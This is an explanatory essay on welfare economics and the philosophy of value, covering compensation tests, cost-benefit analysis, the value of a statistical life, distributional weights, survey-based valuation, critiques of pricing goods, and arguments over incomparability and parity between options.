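Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the theory holds without completeness. A person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and she prefers an option if its expected utility is higher under all of them. If every function sets A at 1 and C at 0, but B ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, she prefers B to a 50 per cent chance of A (with C otherwise) and prefers a 90 per cent chance of A to B. She has no settled preference between B and a 70 per cent chance of A. Whether values actually leave such gaps in a ranking is a separate philosophical dispute.

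Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences in 2015, and found that the overall ranking still has a generalised utilitarian form. The weights can be imprecise as well. Suppose Ann's weight is 1 and we can say only that Bob's is between 0.5 and 2. A policy that raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 1 has a net value between 1 and 2.5, so it is an improvement whatever Bob's exact weight. If it lowers Bob's utility by 2, the net value is anywhere from −1 to 2, and we cannot say whether the policy is an improvement. A utilitarian with imprecise weights can endorse some policies and reject others, but may have no single quantity to maximise.

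David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas went further in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020) by dropping completeness, continuity and independence. They kept a single ranking of lotteries over how well a life goes, and applied it to everyone. Under their theorem, social options for a fixed population are compared as if one person had an equal chance of each position. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Bob 2, and another gives them 5 each. The unequal option has the higher expected value, 6 against 5. But if the ranking of lotteries gives the worse half of the chances two-thirds of the weight, the unequal option is worth about 4.7, so the equal one is better. The method doesn't require a sum, but it still requires interpersonal comparisons, because both people's positions have to appear in the same lottery.

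## Willingness to pay as a measure of public benefit, 1939 to the present

To decide whether to build a dam or restrict a chemical, governments came to rely on adding up what people would pay, a method that grew out of a 1939 reply to Robbins. Almost every such decision leaves somebody worse off. Officials had no measure of people's utilities with which to compare the losses and gains, and theorems about lotteries were little help.

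### The compensation test

Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense, an assumption that Robbins considered unwarranted. The economist Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need this assumption. On his test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers so that nobody ends up worse off than before and somebody ends up better off. Whether they should actually pay was "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion" (quoted in Allan Feldman's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). Hicks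 proposed the same test that year.

A reform might bring a rich man $1,000 and cost a poor woman $900. If he pays her $900, she is no worse off and he keeps $100, so neither has reason to object. If he pays nothing, she is $900 poorer. The reform passes the test in both cases. Anyone who calls it good when he pays nothing must think his gain matters more than her loss, which is the comparison Kaldor hoped to avoid. Friedman makes this objection in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* and adds that the test only makes the comparison less obvious.

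Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that the test is best seen as a test of economic efficiency. Friedman's objection does not defeat that reading, but the reading gives a minister no reason to go ahead unless she also thinks efficiency is worth the woman's $900. Hicks hoped that if a country adopted every change that passed the test, the gains and losses would even out over time and almost everyone would end up ahead. That might happen if everyone had much the same chance of losing each time, but if richer people can always offer more, the same people may keep losing.

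### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose Ann prefers bread and Bob prefers cheese, but each would rather have one of each than two of their favourite.

| Situation | Ann has | Bob has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Two loaves | One piece of cheese |
| Y | One loaf | Two pieces of cheese |

Moving from X to Y helps Bob and hurts Ann. But under Y Bob could give Ann a piece of cheese. She would then have a loaf and a piece of cheese, which she prefers to her two loaves, and he would have one piece, as he did under X. So the move to Y passes. Moving back to X helps Ann and hurts Bob, but under X she could give him a loaf. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to two pieces of cheese, and she would have one loaf, as she did under Y. So the move back passes too.

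Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1950 that this stricter test still depends on how people share the goods. Y fails Scitovsky's test against X, but if Bob gives Ann the piece of cheese under Y, the result passes, even though the country still has the same loaf and two pieces of cheese. Samuelson would approve a change only if, for every way of sharing the old goods, some way of sharing the new ones would be better for everyone. Few real policies are likely to meet that condition.

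### Adding up payments

Cost–benefit analysis applies the compensation test with money. The analyst estimates the most each gainer would pay for a project and the least each loser would accept as compensation, then subtracts the losers' total and the project's cost from the gainers' total. If 600 residents would each pay $50 for a footbridge, 400 would each need $20 to make up for a spoiled view, and the bridge costs $15,000, the net benefit is $30,000 − $8,000 − $15,000, or $7,000. In *How economists bastardized Benthamite utilitarianism*, Reinhardt presents this kind of calculation, which his students did with areas under demand curves, as a version of Bentham's calculus.

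Adding up gains in money can lead to the same contradiction as swaps of bread and cheese. Economists measure a person's gain from a change by the compensating variation, the amount of money she could give up after the change and still be as well off as she was before it. The amount is negative for someone who loses. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total of these amounts can be positive when society moves from one efficient distribution to another, and positive again when it moves back.

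The reason takes only a few lines. Let p be the prices after the change, x Ann's old bundle of goods and y her new one. Her compensating variation is p·y minus the least she would have to spend, at the new prices, to be as well off as before. Her old bundle would do, so that least amount is at most p·x. Hence

compensating variation ≥ p·y − p·x.

If the change only redistributes the same goods, the right-hand sides add up to zero across everyone, so the total gain is never negative. It is positive if anyone can save money by switching to goods that have become cheaper. The same argument works for the move back, with the old prices in place of p.

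The contradiction disappears if the policy does not change relative prices. Economists usually assume this in cost–benefit studies, and the assumption is reasonable for a footbridge but much less so for a tariff on all imported grain. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes the applied economist as hoping that price changes are not too large and making "a leap of faith".

In the United States, presidents required federal agencies to use the method. McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces the requirement to a 1981 order in which Ronald Reagan told agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. In a 1993 order that still governs federal rulemaking, Bill Clinton told agencies to consider benefits that are hard to quantify as well.

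### The value of a statistical life

Many regulations mainly prevent deaths, so an analyst who wants one total has to express a lower risk of death in dollars. Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Removing it prevents one death on average, and together they would pay $10 million. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the change in her risk:

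$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

Economists call this ratio the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks. Nobody in the group has put a price on her own life or anyone else's, and few could pay $10 million to escape certain death. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, calls its version the value of a prevented fatality. *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging public spending, warns that this is not the value of a life and that officials should not use it in rescues.

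We can work out what the ratio measures with expected utility. Let a woman have wealth w and a chance p of dying this year. Her utility is u(w) if she lives and, for simplicity, 0 if she dies, so her expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). Reducing p by a small amount d adds d × u(w). Paying m dollars subtracts about (1 − p)u′(w) × m. She is indifferent when the two are equal, which means that

m/d = u(w) ÷ [(1 − p)u′(w)].

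When p is small, this is close to u(w) divided by u′(w), the utility of being alive divided by the marginal utility of money. If two women enjoy life equally but a dollar matters ten times as much to one of them, she will pay a tenth as much for the same gain in safety. A government that used each woman's own figure would spend ten times as much to save the other.

Governments avoid this by using one average for everybody. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) gives the department's first figure, from 1993, as $2.5 million. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) raised the figure to $9.6 million for a base year of 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 64% between 1993 and 2015, which alone would have raised the figure to $4.1 million. Most of the increase therefore came from other changes, including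 newer research on what people pay for safety. The department used $13.7 million for 2024.

The UK Department for Transport valued preventing a road death at just under £2 million in 2018, and the American figure was several times higher. British officials derived their figure from surveys, while American officials relied mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Green Book leaves the current number to the transport department's data book, and *Forthcoming change* (April 2026) announced an update to it.

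Children have no wages and seldom buy their own safety, so analysts have to use someone else's payment in place of theirs. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's comment that the proposal had "no sound rationale".

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency argued that its old estimates conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, but it would still estimate the reductions in emissions. McCabe, a former EPA official, replies that decision-makers now have costs in dollars but no dollar figure for these health benefits to compare them with.

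Uncertainty about a benefit justifies reporting a range but not leaving the benefit out of the sum, because omitting it has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The Green Book gives this reason for putting a value on safety. The EPA's defenders can answer that the sum doesn't determine the agency's air pollution standards. Mondaq's article points out that the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set them without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits.

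### Weighting the dollars

Since what a person will pay for a small benefit is roughly its utility divided by her marginal utility of money, multiplying the payment by that marginal utility would recover the utility. Nobody can observe marginal utility directly, so analysts assume that it falls with income in the same way for everyone, in proportion to 1/income^η, where η (eta) sets how fast it falls. With η = 1, utility is logarithmic. Measuring everything in the dollars of a person on a reference income gives the weight

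weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η.

The Green Book uses this formula with the national median as the reference income and an exponent of 1.3, which it bases on a review of international evidence. For a median of $50,000, a household on $25,000 has a weight of 2^1.3, or 2.46, and a household on $100,000 has a weight of 0.5^1.3, or 0.41.

Suppose a city can afford one new park. A thousand households with incomes of $100,000 would each pay $300 to have it near them, and a thousand households with incomes of $25,000 would each pay $100. The unweighted totals are $300,000 and $100,000. The weighted totals are about $122,000 and $246,000, so the poorer neighbourhood gets the park. The same is true for any exponent above about 0.79, and most estimates are higher than that.

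The exponent matters more in closer cases. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0 for comparing present people with richer future ones. The ministry therefore uses both 1.0 and 1.3 for what is, in theory, a single number. For someone with one-fifth of the median income, an exponent of 1.0 gives a weight of 5, while 1.3 gives 8.1.

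Weights can also correct for income twice. Suppose the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, so that it is $5 million for a person with an income of $25,000 and $20 million for a person with an income of $100,000. The weights change these values to $12.3 million and $8.1 million, which are fairly close. But if the analyst has already replaced both values with an average of $10 million, the weights change them to $24.6 million and $4.1 million. Saving the poorer person then counts six times as much, though nobody has argued that her life contains six times as much good.

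Hammitt (2026) notes that there is no objective method for comparing people's well-being and concludes that weights must rest on judgement. Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance*, thinks the main estimates should use conventional market values, with the effects on different groups shown alongside so that decision-makers can weigh them. This keeps a contestable exponent out of the main estimates. But an unweighted sum gives everyone a weight of 1, which is the same as setting the exponent at 0. That value is implausible for measuring welfare because it ignores diminishing marginal utility.

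### Circular A-4 and the Green Book

American agencies assess the benefits of regulation under Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget first issued in September 2003. *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (2003) tells agencies to measure benefits by willingness to pay and to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. It leaves the officials who read the analysis to decide how much that distribution matters.

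The Biden administration replaced the earlier version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, on 9 November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to weight benefits and costs by income, and suggested an exponent of 1.4 for calculating the weights. It didn't require weights, and agencies that used them also had to show the unweighted result. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) identifies modelling and data problems with the change. To weight the costs of a rule on factories, for example, an analyst has to know whether shareholders, workers or customers end up paying, and what their incomes are.

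The revision was in force only briefly. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 Donald Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an order directing the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text. The office rescinded the revision in February. In April it also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes, through *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). Agencies had little time to try the weights, but a contributor to *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, for the Food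 and Drug Administration in 2024.

The UK has kept its distributional weights. The 2026 Green Book requires analysts who use them to show weighted and unweighted results together. It also asks for a full analysis of effects on different groups when redistribution is an objective or when distributional effects are highly significant.

The Treasury also limits how far officials can rely on any total. They must not reject a proposal because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a threshold, or use these ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. They also have to consider benefits they can't express in money, along with risk, distribution and the effect on public finances. The Treasury therefore values as much as it can in money, but doesn't tell anyone to maximise the total.

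### When the payments are unstable

Markets provide prices for steel and cement but not for wild birds, so analysts often ask people what they would pay. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, billions of dollars in damages depended on whether such surveys were reliable. Exxon funded research on the question, including *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993) by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked shoppers what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

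| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

People were willing to pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and answer according to how strongly they feel about it, so the number of birds hardly affects the answer. On this account, the $80 reflects an attitude, and it makes little sense to multiply it by the number of households in the country.

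Defenders of the surveys replied that the questionnaire was poor because it described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, which a hurried shopper could reasonably treat as nearly the same. The economist Richard Carson reviewed more than thirty studies that varied the amount of a good and found that in most of them people would pay more for a larger amount. In 1993 a government panel led by Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, reminders of other uses for the money, and a check that answers vary with the size of the benefit.

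These replies show that surveys can still be evidence that people care about birds. But the requirement that people be willing to pay more to save more birds is weak. Survey answers can meet it even if the amounts rise far too slowly with the number of birds to support a value per bird.

A separate problem arises even with ordinary objects. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half the students in a class at Cornell and let them trade with the other half. Because they handed out the mugs at random, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, the students traded between one and four. The typical owner wanted about $5.25, while the typical buyer offered about $2.25 to $2.75. The students had earlier traded tokens with fixed cash values with no such shortfall, so they understood the market.

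A further experiment ruled out the explanation that owners valued the mug more than buyers did because owning it made them slightly richer. It added a group who could choose, at each price, between a mug and the money. These choosers faced the same final outcomes as the owners but hadn't been given a mug first. Their median value was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 and far below the owners' $7.12.

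Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler replied in 2005 that the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would demand to give it up comes from misunderstanding. When they gave people anonymity, training and paid practice, the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but found one for lotteries. Michael Hanemann had already shown that standard theory allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute. A person's wealth limits what she can pay to keep a unique valley, but no amount of money might be enough to compensate her for losing it. This fits a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, in which people demanded on average about seven times what they would pay, but only about three times for ordinary goods.

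Whatever its cause, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept makes the result of a cost–benefit analysis depend on who starts with the right. Suppose a town would pay at most $3 million for clean air and would accept no less than $7 million to give it up, and a factory can avoid polluting for $5 million. If the town has a right to clean air, the factory will avoid polluting because that costs less than compensating the town. If the factory has a right to pollute, it will continue, since the town won't pay enough to cover the $5 million. Either outcome counts as efficient given the initial right. An analyst must therefore choose which of the town's two amounts to use, and neither amount establishes who has the right.

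The Green Book warns that stated preferences "can be unreliable" and allows them only when there is no robust evidence from what people actually do. But it cites surveys as the source of its value for a year of healthy life.

### Posner, Dworkin and the value of wealth

The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the sum of payments matters in its own right. In *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979) and *The Economics of Justice* (1981), he proposed that judges and lawmakers should maximise wealth, meaning the total value of everything in society. He measured a thing's value by the price its owner would demand for it or the price someone without it would offer.

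Posner thought wealth maximisation improved on utilitarianism. A utilitarian has to count a sadist's pleasure, and must approve of his cruelty if he enjoys it enough. Under wealth maximisation, the sadist must buy his victim's consent, as must a man who lives to harm his rival. Posner also thought that markets reward people for being useful, because people usually become rich in them by providing what others will pay for. He accepted the harsh consequence that a person with nothing to offer has no claim on resources unless someone with money cares about her.

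Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) with an example. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, without compensating Derek. Society is now $1 wealthier on Posner's definition. Dworkin thought that it was not better in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh. He then added that Derek is poor, ill and miserable, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and might never read it.

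Posner could answer that the tyrant should have let them trade, since the market was available and both would have gained. This is a good reason to prefer markets to tyrants, because trade respects what Derek wants and leaves him better off. But it gives value to his consent and welfare, and none to the extra dollar. Dworkin allowed that wealth may be useful for getting other things that matter, but denied that it is worth anything apart from them. His example seems decisive on that point. Posner later defended wealth maximisation on more practical grounds, as a rule that works reasonably well for judges.

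### Leaving redistribution to taxes

One can defend unweighted cost–benefit analysis without thinking that wealth is a value. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should be efficient and that governments should help the poor through taxes and benefits.

A rule could make high earners pay poorer accident victims more than the harm they cause, at an average cost of $1,000 a year each. High earners deciding whether to work harder would treat the $1,000 like a tax on high earnings. The rule would also lead them to waste money on excessive precautions, say $100 a year each. Replacing it with damages equal to the harm and a $1,000 tax on high earnings would not change their incentive to work, would give the poor the same amount and would save the $100. A government can therefore help the poor more cheaply through the tax.

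The argument depends on the government changing the tax. If it adopts the efficient rule and leaves taxes unchanged, the poor receive only the possibility of compensation, as under Kaldor's test. The argument also works best for losses that money can compensate for, which excludes an early death.

*Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant's complaint that White House cost–benefit rules also apply to tax and transfer regulations. An unweighted sum treats any transfer as neutral, so the analysis ignores the purpose of the regulation and counts mainly the paperwork. Anyone who leaves redistribution to the tax system therefore needs some other way to judge that system.

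### Adler's social welfare function

In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) and *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes replacing the sum of payments with a social welfare function, which could judge both. An analyst first predicts each person's income, health and other circumstances under each policy. She converts these into a number for how well that person's life goes, on a scale that applies to everyone, and then uses an explicit rule to rank the lists of numbers. A utilitarian rule adds up the numbers in each list, while a prioritarian rule, which Adler favours, first transforms them so that gains to the worse off count for more. When outcomes are uncertain, the analyst also needs a rule for combining the possibilities.

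Distributional weights approximate this for small changes in income. Adler's method can also handle large changes, and it requires the analyst to state what she counts as well-being. Suppose policy A gives $10,000 to someone on $100,000 a year, and policy B gives $3,000 to someone on $25,000. If well-being is the logarithm of income, A adds 0.095 and B adds 0.113, so a utilitarian prefers B even though A gives more money. If B gives only $2,300, it adds 0.088 and a utilitarian prefers A.

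A prioritarian may still prefer B at $2,300, but this depends on which level of well-being counts as zero. The table uses the square root of well-being as the prioritarian's function.

| Rule | Gain from A ($10,000) | Gain from B ($2,300) | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up dollars | 10,000 | 2,300 | A |
| Add up well-being | 0.0953 | 0.0880 | A |
| Add up square roots, with zero at an income of $1,000 | 0.0221 | 0.0244 | B |
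| Add up square roots, with zero at an income of $1 | 0.0140 | 0.0138 | A |

Adler builds his scale from preferences over lotteries between whole lives, not from people's purchases. Sen and Weymark's question about whether such numbers measure well-being therefore applies to his scale too. He accepts that choosing the zero and the prioritarian's function takes moral judgement.

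## Objections that goods cannot share one scale, 1950s to the present

Adler's method and cost–benefit analysis differ over what to add up, but both assume that every outcome has a place on one scale. Critics of this assumption often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that goods such as friendship should be valued in a particular way, and that pricing them misrepresents or damages them. The second is that with some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good.

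The claim that some goods should not be sold and the claim that some goods cannot be ranked could each be true without the other. Selling votes may be wrong even if everyone agrees exactly how much a vote matters, and two ordinary jobs may be impossible to rank even though nobody objects to people being paid for either.

### Different ways of valuing

In *Value in ethics and economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed asking how we value things instead of how much. We use a hammer, but we love a child and respect a colleague. Someone who values a hammer for its use would be willing to swap it for a better one, but a parent who was willing to do that with a child would not love the child.

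*Anderson’s criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout, lists her basic claims. Markets are the best way to realise some values but not others, and letting people buy a good can make it impossible to value it in other ways. Suppose a town starts selling its medals for bravery at $5,000 each. Nobody has to buy one, but a woman who earned hers can no longer wear it as an honour, because people will assume she paid for it. Anderson thinks of freedom as having a wide range of significant ways to express different valuations, so limiting markets can make people freer. The argument fits medals better than kidneys, because a man could still give his sister a kidney out of love if strangers were selling theirs.

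Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, separates two objections to markets. The first is that poverty can coerce people into selling, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed his family. This objection disappears in a society where nobody is desperate. The second is that a sale can corrupt the thing sold. If selling organs degrades the human body, it is wrong for rich and poor alike. When Canada's federal police sold Disney the right to market the Mountie image for $2.5 million a year, a Toronto newspaper complained, "It's not the price that rankles. It's the sale." Distributional weights adjust for differences in income, so they would not have answered that complaint.

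Sandel still allows people to weigh corruption against other things. He describes a country doctor in Georgia who sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965, sometimes after persuading a pregnant woman not to have an abortion. Sandel says it is arguable that avoiding an abortion and finding loving parents for the child outweighed the wrong of the sale. He also accepts that banning an objectionable sale may do more harm than good. A utilitarian could weigh the same considerations, as long as corruption makes somebody's life worse.

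The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject a large class of these objections. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post about the pair's article of the same name, Brennan calls the objections semiotic because they treat markets as a kind of language in which some sales express the wrong attitude. He and Jaworski reply that the meaning of a payment is a convention. If a market in kidneys would save lives but people find it disrespectful, saving those lives is a reason to change the convention. *Revisiting the Moral Limits of Markets* quotes their slogan, "If you may do it for free, you may do it for money."

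A judge may acquit an innocent man for free but not for money. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that the judge's office already forbids the payment, but then the slogan needs an exception for duties like hers, and friends and parents have duties too. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that what markets symbolise varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of markets, but he thinks many of the objections are about a person's normative stance, not about symbols. For example, a man who sells a stranger his seat at a friend's wedding has treated the friendship as something he can trade, whatever his neighbours think of ticket sales. The philosopher Booth, whose view Jonker discusses, argues that in any culture, anyone who accepts a market price communicates that the good is open to that kind of comparison.

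Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, accepts that selling a few goods, such as friendship, destroys them, but finds that worries about corruption give little guidance on other goods. This seems the most serious problem for Sandel. Even if selling kidneys corrupts something, we can't decide whether to allow it without judging how much the corruption matters compared with the lives that selling them would save.

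### Taboo trade-offs

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing certain comparisons is part of being a friend or a parent. In his view, someone who would abandon a friend for enough money has misunderstood friendship. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked to put a monetary value on their children find the question offensive as well as confusing.

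In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured this reaction in 127 libertarian, conservative, liberal and socialist students recruited from campus political groups. The students judged five routine transactions, such as paying a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

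The students also rated how willing they were to join a campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Those who had just judged the taboo deals were more willing than those who had not, averaging 5.68 against 4.35 among liberals and 5.46 against 4.48 among conservatives. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely thinking about such deals may make people feel contaminated, though reading about them may also have made the threat seem more real.

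In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who faced one of two choices. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Tetlock and colleagues call this second choice a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. Participants also read whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

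| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage after long thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johnny or $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought worse of Robert if he agonised over whether to save Johnny or keep the million, but better of him if he agonised over whether to save Johnny or another boy. When he saved Johnny instead of keeping the million, outrage was 1.51 if he decided at once and 3.43 if he took his time, although Johnny lived in both cases.

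These results fit Raz's account of how people understand their commitments, but they don't show that Johnny's life and $1 million are incomparable. Better equipment would presumably save other patients, and if it saved three children, Robert's choice would be a tragic trade-off after all. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. The patients and the money are the same under either description, so people's outrage is poor evidence of how much each matters. Their later acceptance is poor evidence too, since a good speaker can talk people into a bad trade.

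### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied how a price affects behaviour at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine from week 17. The other four centres never had one. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published data.

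| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini sum up the lasting effect as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They also found that people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer to questions from an IQ test did worse than people paid only the flat fee for taking part.

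Their other explanation involves no change in attitude. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and its removal gave them no reason to fear anything worse. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. In later online surveys about the same situation, people said that a fine would make them less likely to be late. A survey is weaker evidence than parents' behaviour, but the original result comes from only six centres in one part of one city.

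Even if the first explanation is correct, we can't tell from the experiment whether the change was bad. Parents gained some flexibility, teachers lost unpaid time, and the owners kept the fines. Parents may also have become less considerate. Someone who thinks that last loss matters most has to weigh it against the parents' gain, and the number of late arrivals doesn't show how much weight each should get.

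### Two careers

A taboo trade-off can be an easy choice. Participants in Tetlock's experiment thought best of Robert when he found it easy to put Johnny before the money. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) used 22 scenarios to separate choices that people find taboo from those they find merely difficult or confusing. Gaps in a ranking can also arise in choices that offend nobody.

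Isaiah Berlin gave the idea its best-known political form in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He held that people have many ultimate goals, such as liberty and equality, that these conflict, and that there is no single scale for deciding how much of one to give up for another. But someone with many goals may still be able to rank every option, as the shopper who wanted both bread and cheese could rank every basket. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that whether a choice is hard depends on the options, not the goals. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake serve very different goals, but the choice between them is easy.

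Raz made the claim about options. He called two options incommensurate when neither is better and they are not of equal value. ("Incomparable" is a clearer word for this, because things without a common unit can still have a ranking.) The usual argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, applies it to careers in accounting and skydiving. Suppose a woman who is suited to both has thought hard about them and finds neither better. Someone then adds $500 a year to the accountant's salary. The argument goes as follows:

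1. Accounting is not better than skydiving, and skydiving is not better than accounting.
2. Accounting with the raise is better than accounting without it.
3. Accounting with the raise is not better than skydiving.
4. If accounting and skydiving were equally good, anything better than accounting would be better than skydiving.
5. So accounting and skydiving are not equally good.

If two weights balance exactly, adding a gram to one tips the scales. The $500 does not settle the woman's choice, so the careers were not balanced in that way.

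Someone choosing between two careers may not know which is better. Similarly, if she can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins, adding one coin to the left jar won't help her, even though one jar holds more or they hold the same number. Wang replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, and still find the choice hard. The difficulty therefore need not come from being unable to predict the consequences. But he may also not know how much each consequence matters, and nobody has a way to measure that as they could count the coins. Most philosophers who work on these cases think the difficulty is more than ignorance, but the argument doesn't prove it.

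### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

When a woman is choosing between two careers, and neither is better but they are not equally good, Raz thinks no further comparison holds between them. She has good reasons for each career and may act on either set.

Chang thinks this conclusion is premature. Mozart and Michelangelo seem hard to rank for creativity, but both are clearly better than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad composer in Philosophy Etc's (2007) version of the argument. Suppose we improve a hopeless artist in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with him at the start, and it is hard to believe that one tiny step makes them incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. By the small-improvement argument, neither is better and they are not equal. Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on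 a par. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes her description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" although they differ greatly in kind.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this chain of tiny steps is probably a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. "Comparable with Mozart" may be vague in the same way. If it is precise, one step in the chain may be enough to end comparability, and Chang can't rule that out without assuming her conclusion. Elson's objection considerably weakens the case for parity, but it does not affect the small-improvement argument.

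John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague. Suppose we raise the accountant's salary a dollar at a time from nothing, where skydiving is the better career, to $1 million, where accounting is. For some range of salaries in between, Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that accounting is better. Step 1 of the small-improvement argument is the definite claim that neither career is better, so on his view it isn't true.

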